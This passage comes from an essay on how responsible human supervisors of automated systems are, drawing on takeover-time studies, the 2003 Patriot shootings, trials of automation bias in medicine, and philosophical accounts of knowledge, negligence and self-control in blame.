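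These times are shorter than a driver needs to make a sound decision. The earliest sign of a takeover is her hands moving to the wheel or her foot to the pedal. Liang and colleagues leave this movement out of their definition because it takes about the same time in very different situations, which suggests that it is largely a reflex. A driver can reach for the brake when an alarm sounds without knowing what is in front of her or how close the lorry behind her is. To choose between braking and swerving, she has to find the hazard, judge how fast it is approaching and check the next lane.

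Her first conscious action can also come before she has done all this. Researchers usually record it when the wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than a tenth of its travel. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a time budget of seven seconds acted after 2.89 seconds on average, yet they still had poor awareness of the situation. Liang and colleagues compared recommended time budgets with takeover times from the same studies and found that the budgets were on average 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds.

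Wang and Zhou found a similar delay on real roads. They studied cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the danger by the time until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the lowest value in the five seconds after the switch was lower than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they had taken control. A driver can therefore have full control of a car for a second or more before she has made it any safer. This delay is not evidence that she misjudged the situation, since even a perfect driver needs time to slow a car that is closing on another.

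An investigator who asks whether a supervisor had time to act should therefore include the time needed to notice the problem, understand it, choose an action, carry it out and wait for the machine to respond. Ana would probably need longer than a driver, because she isn't looking at the road and must first work out which of her twelve vehicles is in trouble. But a longer warning is not always better, as Liang and colleagues report that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They also point out that when drivers have too little time, an accident may result from the system's design and not only from the driver's behaviour.

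### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American missile crew that shot down a British aircraft in March 2003 had about a minute to decide, far longer than most drivers need to take over from an automated car. The crew was operating Patriot, a US Army air defence system in which a computer classifies what the radar detects. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot.

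The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shooting. As a Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The inquiry considered these criteria much too broad. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself but received no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the aircraft's equipment without warning the airmen. The battery's crew saw a missile coming straight at them on their display and fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

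The crew seem to have had the power to prevent this, since they could have held their fire and a minute is long enough to do so. But holding fire was a very unattractive option, because if the display had been right, waiting might have killed them. The Army had also trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a nearby battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace and had few ways of finding out in that minute whether they should hold fire.

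The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account suggests that the battery was in automatic mode, so it is unclear whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. The second shooting more clearly involved a veto. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby, so that even in automatic mode nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile had no ballistic missile to hit and instead destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

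An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the operators could still have stopped this one until it reached the aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted it. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. In his view, the launch crew probably did not know that they had shot down an F-18, because the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile. Aborting the missile could have saved the pilot, but those able to do it had little reason to think they should.

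People other than the operators had more time to prevent the deaths and aircraft losses. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because the causes went back to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) also treats software choices by senior procurement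 officials and contractors as central, without denying that human error played a part.

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The crews and their missiles were as capable as before, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. According to Hawley, the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The rule protected friendly aircraft by removing an option the crews might have needed to protect troops on the ground.

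### An experiment with fewer options

Software can also remove only some of the options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person in charge. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew into ten emergencies, such as bad weather. An alarm sounded thirty seconds into each flight. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

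One of the four groups of participants could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from one to seven.

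Participants with a single action chose correctly more often, and decided faster, than those in any other group. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to have prevented it and less knowledgeable about it. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but it may have missed smaller ones. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Participants with one action and those with six rated the AI system's responsibility differently, although Faas and colleagues report no change in the abstract.

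The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since the group with one action did better mainly because the software was right. When the only available action is the correct one, a participant can go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Real software would sometimes grey out the action that was needed. The participants also had no special expertise, and no real drones were at risk.

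The experiment measured *felt* responsibility, which is different from being responsible. A person can feel responsible for an accident she could not have prevented, or feel innocent of one that she caused. Nobody in this study could have saved the tenth drone, yet participants with six possible actions felt more responsible than participants with only one. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but in the tenth emergency all six actions were pseudo-options. The appearance of choice may be enough to produce the feeling, or participants may have carried it over from the nine earlier rounds, in which their choices had mattered. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but either way an employer could not show that supervisors have real power by asking them whether they feel responsible.

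### Safety or choice

If removing options makes people safer, it may be worth making the supervisor less responsible. A pedestrian benefits more from avoiding an injury than from having someone to blame for it. Suppose that supervisors with a free choice handle 900 of every 1,000 emergencies well, while the single action that the software selects works in 990. Preserving the supervisors' choice and responsibility would then lead to 90 more bad outcomes per 1,000 emergencies. Hawley is wary of automation, but even he accepts a nearly automatic system when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who tried to control every shot could not keep up.

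Some restrictions also take no power away from the supervisor, such as greying out a pseudo-option, an action that could never have helped. If Frankfurt is right, she might even be responsible for taking the only action left, provided she took it for her own reasons. When a restriction does remove her responsibility, the people who decided on it may still be responsible, since they had time to think about it and could have decided differently.

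The main argument against accepting the loss is that a supervisor is most useful when the machine is wrong. If Patriot's software had left its crew no way to hold fire, they could not have saved the Tornado even if they had known what it was. Sterz and colleagues argue more generally that a supervisor can reduce a risk effectively only if she has causal power over it and enough knowledge and self-control, and that these same conditions make her responsible. A restriction that removes her responsibility for a risk by removing her power over it therefore also stops her from protecting anyone against it. The public may still be safer, but only because of the software, and her employer can no longer cite her as a safeguard.

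Faas and colleagues look for a compromise in which designers remove ineffective options but leave a meaningful choice. Their results offer limited support for this, since leaving supervisors two or four actions preserved the feeling of responsibility but did not measurably improve decisions. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-options to make a person look in charge. They think it would be unreasonable to hold a supervisor responsible if the software left her one suitable and one unsuitable action. That seems too generous, because someone who knowingly picked the unsuitable one could surely be blamed for what followed.

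Another compromise is to let the software select one action and give the supervisor a working way to refuse it. In the example with 1,000 emergencies, suppose she refuses 8 of the software's 10 bad choices and so prevents the harm, but also refuses 20 of its 990 good ones, with bad results. There are then 22 bad outcomes, compared with 10 for the software alone and 100 for supervisors with a free choice. If the outcomes are equally serious, the power to refuse improves safety only when supervisors reject more bad choices than good ones. Here it leads to 12 more bad outcomes than the software alone, which is hard to justify merely so that someone can be held responsible. The answer would change if the 8 errors she caught were much more serious than the 20 she introduced, such as firing on a friendly aircraft.

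## What a supervisor must understand

A supervisor needs *epistemic access* to tell the software's bad choices from its good ones. Sterz and colleagues define this as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. Blame depends on similar knowledge, because moral responsibility has an epistemic condition. Philosophers disagree about what a person must be aware of before others can blame her, and about whether she must have it consciously in mind. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people keep track of a machine that usually works, and their findings affect what we can fairly expect a supervisor to know.

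### What a person has to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To deserve blame, John may have to be aware of four things:

- *What he is doing.* If John thinks the button is a light switch, or has no idea that Mary is on the treadmill, he doesn't know that he is making her fall.
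- *The moral significance of doing it.* Some philosophers think he must believe that the act is wrong. Others think he only has to be aware of what makes it wrong, which is that it will hurt Mary.
- *The likely consequences.* On a strict view, he must have foreseen that Mary might break her arm. On a looser view, it is enough that he foresaw that someone might get hurt.
- *The alternatives.* Neil Levy holds that we can blame a person only if he believed that he could do something else. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, using a variant of Frankfurt's example. She argues that someone who knows he has no alternative can still be to blame, as long as this knowledge doesn't affect his decision.

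The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also lists knowing *how* to perform the action. An operator may know that she should stop a vehicle and that there is a command to do so, but not where to find it in the menus.

The dispute about moral significance matters when someone knows the facts but sees nothing wrong. Suppose Ana notices that her vehicles pass dangerously close to cyclists and thinks this is acceptable. If blame requires believing that the act is wrong, she has an excuse, unless she is to blame for lacking that belief. Philosophers who think blame responds to a lack of concern for other people would not excuse her, because she knowingly let the vehicles endanger cyclists.

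Awareness in this sense usually requires less than knowledge. Gideon Rosen describes Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist, a notorious liar who often sold sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had poor grounds for believing the powder was poison, so he did not *know* that it was, but he is no less to blame. Similarly, an operator who sends out a vehicle because she doesn't care that its brakes are bad cannot defend herself by saying she had only heard a rumour about them.

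### Consciously in mind or within reach

Michael Zimmerman thinks that a person is to blame only if her belief that she was doing wrong played a part in her reasons for acting. He argues that this belief must therefore be *occurrent*, meaning that she has it consciously in mind when she acts. In his view, a belief she isn't thinking of plays no part in her reasons, because nobody can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, without thinking of it.

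Zimmerman's opponents accept *dispositional* beliefs, which a person holds without currently thinking of them. Someone who goes to the park because she needs a break also relies on her belief that the park is pleasant, even if it never crosses her mind. Zimmerman's requirement would also excuse too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, and nobody should escape blame simply by not thinking about what they are doing. Zimmerman can still blame such people for an earlier choice that left them ignorant, but only if they made that choice knowing it was wrong.

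Other philosophers think a weaker belief is enough for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who believes her act may well be wrong can deserve blame for going ahead, even if her uncertainty is not her fault. This standard is useful for supervisors, who more often suspect that something is wrong than know it.

A more radical group, the *capacitarians*, hold that a person can be to blame without any awareness if she should and could have been aware. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She bore the dog no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes would not have been wrong. Yet many people blame her, because she could have remembered.

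Capacitarians have to explain what "could have remembered" means. On Sher's account, Alessandra had the capacity if she would have remembered in an appropriate range of similar situations. Critics ask how wide this range is. It seems wrong to credit her with the capacity if she would rarely remember the dog during such a dispute, but if remembering in a single imaginable situation is enough, almost everyone has it. Randolph Clarke looks instead at how she has done in similar past situations. Levy objects more fundamentally that we do not notice or remember things at will, so whether such a capacity operates on a particular occasion is partly chance. He thinks nobody can reasonably expect a chance event of someone.

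Suppose one of Ana's vehicles sees badly in low sun. She learned this in training but doesn't think of it one evening, and the vehicle hits someone. On Zimmerman's view, she was ignorant at the time, so any blame has to come from something she did earlier. If dispositional beliefs count as awareness, she was aware of the danger. A capacitarian could blame her even if nobody had told her about the problem, provided the signs were on her screen and she was able to recognise them. On that view, evidence about how often trained people notice such signs is relevant to blame. If nearly everyone in her position misses them, it is hard to maintain that she could have known, although a group's average does not settle what one member can do.

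### What Ana has to know

According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor usually has to understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, how she can influence the system, and what effects that would have. She also has to judge which of those effects is best, which sometimes takes social or cultural knowledge. Philosophers' accounts of what a person must be aware of to be morally responsible lead to similar requirements for Ana.

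| Content of awareness | What Ana has to know | How she might fail to know it |
|---|---|---|
| What she is doing | Which vehicle she is letting run, and its state | Her screen shows a moving vehicle as parked |
| Moral significance | That a person is in danger | A child on the camera feed looks like a bag |
| Consequences | The vehicle's limits, and what it will do if she stops it or leaves it alone | She expects it to brake for a cyclist, but it cannot detect cyclists at night |
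| Alternatives | Her means of intervention | Nobody told her about the loudspeaker |
| How to act | The steps that carry out a command | An update moved the stop command to another menu |

A supervisor can learn the vehicles' limits and the commands before her shift, because they change slowly, and hold them as dispositional beliefs. A vehicle's present state changes by the second, so she has to find it out while she works. She also has to combine the two, because knowing that low sun blinds the cameras helps only if she remembers it at sunset. Training can give her the general facts, but the display and her workload largely determine whether she can connect them with what is on the screen in time.

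Sterz and colleagues require a supervisor to know only enough to achieve her objectives. If Ana sees a vehicle heading for a pedestrian and knows that the stop command works, she doesn't need to know why the vehicle failed to brake.

### How much of the inner working matters

Ana doesn't need to read the software's code. It is less clear whether she needs to know what led the software to a particular output. On one view, tested reliability is enough. People trust a thermometer without knowing how it works because others have checked it against known temperatures. If engineers have found a system reliable in enough cases like the present one, a supervisor who knows this has good grounds for relying on it.

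A reliability figure describes many cases together, but a supervisor is there for the cases in which the system fails. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a medical system called DocBot that is right about 90% of patients, supervised by doctors who are right about 80%, and asks how often the doctors will be able to tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' errors are independent of DocBot's. Among 100 patients, a doctor and DocBot will disagree on 26, and DocBot will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. If the doctor always follows DocBot, she gets 90 patients right, and if she always overrules it when they disagree, she gets 80. She would get 98 if she could recognise which of them was right in each disagreement. Knowing that DocBot is right 90% of the time gives her reason to defer in all 26 disagreements,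 but it doesn't help her identify the 8 in which she should overrule it.

The rival view is that she needs the system's reasons, meaning the features of the case that led to the output. In 2022, Kevin Baum and colleagues defended explanations that give such reasons. They can provide a supervisor with specific grounds for rejecting a recommendation or changing her own mind. If DocBot recommends surgery because of a shadow on a scan, the doctor may see that the shadow is a smudge on the lens, or realize that DocBot has found something she overlooked.

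An explanation can also mislead the supervisor, either because it doesn't match the process that produced the output or because it makes a wrong answer sound convincing. She may also have no time to use it, since nobody can study a list of reasons in the three seconds before a collision.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the standard depends on the job. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a systematic review which concluded that, in medicine, opaque but accurate systems may be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions call for a justification that people can interpret. The standard can't depend on risk alone, though, because Ana's job is dangerous but leaves her no time to consider reasons. She can use knowledge of the conditions in which the tests apply. If engineers tested the vehicles only in daylight, she should know that before dusk. A doctor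 with an hour to spare can do more with reasons, if she can check them.

### Situation awareness

Engineers call a person's grasp of what is happening around her *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Ana perceives a figure at the kerb and a vehicle moving at a steady speed. She comprehends that the figure is a man stepping into the road and that the vehicle has not reacted to him. She projects that the vehicle will hit him unless she stops it.

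Perception, understanding and prediction can each fail while the others are intact. A frozen camera feed prevents perception. An operator who sees everything clearly may not realise that a steady speed is a bad sign at a crossing, or may realise it but misjudge how long the vehicle takes to stop. An investigator therefore has to find out what the operator failed to grasp before concluding that she should have known better.

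Situation awareness tends to decline when a person only watches. A driver keeps looking for information because she needs it to steer, and she soon sees from the car's response if she has misread the road. A supervisor can go an hour without using what she sees, so nothing corrects her if her understanding of the situation is out of date. Boredom makes long watches harder still, but awareness declines even without it. When the supervisor has to act, she must first rebuild her understanding, which is one reason drivers in the takeover experiments could resume steering before they understood the traffic.

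To predict what a machine will do, a supervisor must also know its weaknesses, and she may not learn them from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw results showing that all were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn from this evidence that the AI was wrong. An employer therefore cannot assume that a supervisor will discover a system's faults just by working with it.

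### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although she has information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Ana would commit the first if she accepted the label "plastic bag" for a shape that was visibly a child, and the second if she never looked at the feed because no alarm had sounded.

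*Complacency* is the related tendency to rely on a machine without monitoring it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both tendencies to how people divide their limited attention.

A supervisor with limited attention may have good reason to give less of it to a reliable system. Suppose checking one of a vehicle's decisions takes Ana five seconds. If one decision in 100 is dangerous, she finds a dangerous one about every eight minutes of checking. If the vehicles improve until only one in 10,000 is dangerous, she has to check for almost fourteen hours to find one. She could spend that time answering alarms or helping a stuck vehicle. As the vehicles improve, she therefore has more reason to attend to other tasks, and she becomes less likely to catch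 the errors that remain.

This reasoning can excuse Ana for not having looked, unless her role required her to watch every feed. It is a much weaker excuse once she has seen a warning sign. Suppose she thinks she sees a child, but the software classifies the shape as a bag, and in her experience the software is right in 95 of 100 such disagreements. She can reasonably believe it is a bag. But a needless stop delays the vehicle by a minute, while driving on has a one in twenty chance of hitting a child, so she ought to stop anyway. Guerrero's principle of caution also implies that she should stop.

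People can also trust machines too little. Medical Economics describes *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical is therefore a risky remedy for overtrust, because they may reject more good outputs as well as more bad ones.

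### When professionals receive wrong advice

Several recent trials have measured what happens when professionals receive wrong advice from an AI system. Most come from medicine, where researchers can establish the right answer in advance. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received the recommendations without them.

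Reviewers scored the quality of each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

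The course evidently did not keep the physicians from being misled, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from the help that the other group missed. The advice was also wrong in half of the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors give physicians more chances to go wrong but should also make them more suspicious, so people could miss a larger or smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

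*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell with AI assistance in 32 observations, and the investigators attributed 12 of these losses to pathologists adopting the model's error. Those 12 are a tenth of the observations in which the model was wrong. The errors were the model's own, not planted by researchers, and pathologists could check the tissue images themselves.

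Noticing an error does not always lead people to reject it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes put a breast image in the correct category although the AI estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, these people seem to have been receptive to a reason for doubt without reacting to it. That makes ignorance a weaker excuse for them, although some of the trainees may have taken the estimate as evidence that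 they had missed something.

People defer to other people as well as to machines. In breast screening, two readers often examine the same images in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI system with second readers who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI system. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI system, at the threshold the researchers had chosen, wrongly flagged more healthy women than the human first readers did.

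### Whether explanations help

If supervisors need reasons, explanations should help people reject wrong outputs. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students, in which misleading explanations made the students less accurate and correct explanations were not significantly better than none. Novices may be easier to mislead than professionals, so this result does not transfer directly to experienced supervisors.

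In an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Explanations from a large language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. They also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

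In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of support, citations to medical sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

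The system's wrong answers misled physicians mostly when they thought a cited source supported those answers. Among physicians who had been right when the system was wrong, those who saw no support for the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have read its source more generously. Relying on citations was still reasonable, because the system was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters saw a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not.

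A more successful approach gave physicians a second opinion on the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from a later version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

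A system can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so its justification does little to help anyone tell them apart. The traffic light, by contrast, could change colour when the answer was wrong. It helps only as far as the other models make different mistakes, and a supervisor who simply obeys it is trusting several machines instead of one. Still, the trial suggests that she needs explanations she can check against evidence from outside the system. This fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more as outputs become harder to verify independently.

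### Loss of skill

Expertise gives people some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts tended to trust wrong diagnostic advice, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. This is apparently the same research that HospiMedica covers.

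Experts acquire this ability through practice, which automation can take away. A person may then keep her post and her certificate while gradually losing a capacity her responsibility depends on. This differs from a lapse of attention, because an inattentive expert could have seen the error if she had looked, while someone who has lost the skill may look at the error and not recognize it.

The best-known evidence concerns endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. A 2025 observational study looked at their detection rates in colonoscopy after they had worked with AI, and Medical Economics cites loss of proficiency among them as "already documented". An observational study cannot establish that much, because when researchers compare results before and after doctors start using a system, without assigning it at random, the patients or the workload may also have changed. Even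 if AI did cause a decline, the doctors might still have the skill but make less effort without the system's help.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by asking the doctors to work without AI for a few weeks and seeing how quickly they recover. A doctor who returns to her old standard within a day had probably kept the capacity but stopped using it fully, while one who needs months of retraining had lost it, at least temporarily.

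The distinction affects blame. If Ana used to drive vehicles remotely every day but has not done so for two years, it may be unfair to judge her by what she could once have noticed. Sher makes this point about past performance in general, because a person may have lost a capacity since then. Her employer could still deserve blame if it gave her no practice, and so could Ana if she skipped practice sessions. If she knows her skill has faded, she also has a duty to tell someone before her next shift, and that duty does not depend on the skill.

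## Intention, attention and self-control

A supervisor can have a working stop button, enough time and the skill she needs, and still let someone get hurt. She may want the harm, accept it, knowingly risk it or fail to notice it coming. How much blame she deserves depends partly on which of these happened. It also depends on whether she was able to stay attentive, a capacity that dull or repetitive work can weaken.

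### Degrees of fault

Suppose one of Ana's vehicles is heading for a man on a crossing, and this time she has a working button and ten seconds in which to press it. She doesn't press it, and the vehicle injures him. Her fault could take any of four forms:

- *Intended harm.* Ana recognises the man as a neighbour she hates and lets the vehicle run so that it will hit him.
- *Foreseen harm.* She has nothing against him and knows that the vehicle will hit him, but a stop would make a delivery late and cost her a bonus.
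- *Recklessness.* She thinks the vehicle will probably brake by itself, knows that it might not, and lets it run for the sake of the bonus.
- *Negligence.* She is planning her holiday and doesn't look at the camera feed, although an alarm is sounding. It never occurs to her that someone might be in danger.

We can tell intended harm from foreseen harm by asking how Ana would feel if the man jumped clear. She would be disappointed if she hated him and relieved if she only wanted her bonus. Unlike a negligent person, a reckless person is aware of the risk. The vehicle's log might show an alarm, no command and a collision in all four cases, so an investigator needs other evidence of what Ana saw and thought.

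Negligence also differs from innocent ignorance. Amaya's *Negligence* illustrates the difference with Annie, who fries chicken in peanut oil for a friend with a peanut allergy. If she remembers the allergy and hopes for the best, she is reckless. If her roommate has filled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil and she has no reason to suspect it, she is blameless. She is negligent if she forgets the allergy, if she fails to connect peanuts with peanut oil, or if she doesn't check the bottle although her roommate has swapped the oil several times before. Similarly, a frozen feed that shows an empty street would normally excuse Ana, but not if the feed had frozen twice that week and she hadn't checked it.

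Blame is usually greatest for intended harm, less for recklessness and least for negligence. This order is reliable only when the harms are similar, since recklessly sending a vehicle with bad brakes past a school is worse than deliberately splashing a neighbour.

### Why good intentions are not required

Responsibility seems to require the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The intention does not have to be good, because otherwise malice would be an excuse. Sterz and colleagues treat suitable intentions as a condition of effective supervision but leave them out of their definition of responsibility. They imagine a racist who supervises a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He knows what he is doing and has full control over it, so he is fully responsible, even though his supervision does more harm than good.

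A supervisor who has a seizure at the controls isn't responsible for what she fails to do during it, even if her intentions are excellent. So although hiring conscientious people makes harm less likely, it doesn't by itself make them fair targets of blame when harm occurs.

### The dispute over negligence

Negligence is the hardest of the four forms to explain, because the person neither intended the harm nor noticed the risk. Those Amaya calls *voluntarists* hold that people are responsible only for what they intentionally do or omit and for the consequences they intend or foresee. In the case where Ana is planning her holiday, this view makes her responsible for the injury only if some earlier choice of hers does. Most people would still blame her, but philosophers who share that judgment disagree about what justifies the blame.

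One group, including Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith, looks at a person's *quality of will*, meaning how much she cares about what matters morally. Amaya tests this idea on Randy, who promises to buy groceries for his wife's party, becomes absorbed in thoughts about work and drives straight home. If he forgot because he cares little about her plans, his forgetting reveals a fault in his attitudes. But he may care as much as anyone would and have fallen into his usual routine. Amaya calls this kind of lapse a *slip* and thinks it would be a mistake to infer from it that Randy doesn't care.

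Capacitarians can blame Randy for a slip because they base blame on a capacity he had and didn't use. Their view works best for what Amaya calls *performance mistakes*, in which someone knows enough to act well but fails to bring that knowledge to mind. We can recognise such a mistake by asking what would have corrected it. If a colleague would only have had to say "look at vehicle six", Ana already had the knowledge she needed. If the colleague would have had to explain what the alarm meant, Ana lacked competence, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing a standard she could not meet.

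Amaya reports two arguments for blaming people for negligence. Blame is fair if they had a fair opportunity to behave well, and it may teach people to take more care. A critic can object that a careless person doesn't know she is being careless, so a rule against carelessness cannot guide her at that moment. The reply is that blame works more slowly, by changing her habits.

Sceptics such as Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that we blame negligent people because we see a bad outcome and wrongly infer a bad attitude behind it. Amaya cites experiments that count against this explanation. Participants blamed negligent people while accepting that those people had not known they were doing wrong, and in one study participants did so before learning the outcome. These results show that people's blame doesn't depend on that particular error, but not that the blame is justified.

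Every summer in the United States, about 30 toddlers die in hot cars after someone accidentally leaves them there. Typically a parent means to stop at day care but drives straight to work. According to Amaya, some of these parents are never prosecuted, while others have been sentenced to up to 15 years in prison. A quality-of-will theorist cannot blame a devoted parent who forgot, while a capacitarian can, but only if the parent was able to remember that morning. Ana's case is difficult for the same reason, since a slip might be a failure to use her attention or a sign that her attention had reached its limit.

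The usual legal test is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. People apply it badly after an accident, because knowing the outcome makes the harm seem more predictable than it was. Amaya suggests looking instead at familiar rules of care, such as never leaving a small child alone beside a full bath. For Ana, the rule might be to look at the feed whenever an alarm sounds. An investigator can check whether she looked, and doesn't have to guess how likely the accident had seemed. This test is fair only if a person in her job can keep to the rule for a whole shift.

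### Self-control and dull work

Sterz and colleagues define *self-control* as the ability to decide on any course of action in one's situation and then follow it through. A split-second decision can count. They would normally regard a supervisor as self-controlled if she hits the stop button by reflex when she sees a robot about to injure a worker.

They say that by self-control they mean Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, but their definition requires more. If Ana would have frozen in panic had she considered pressing the button, she could not have decided to press it, so she does not meet the definition. She may still have guidance control, however.

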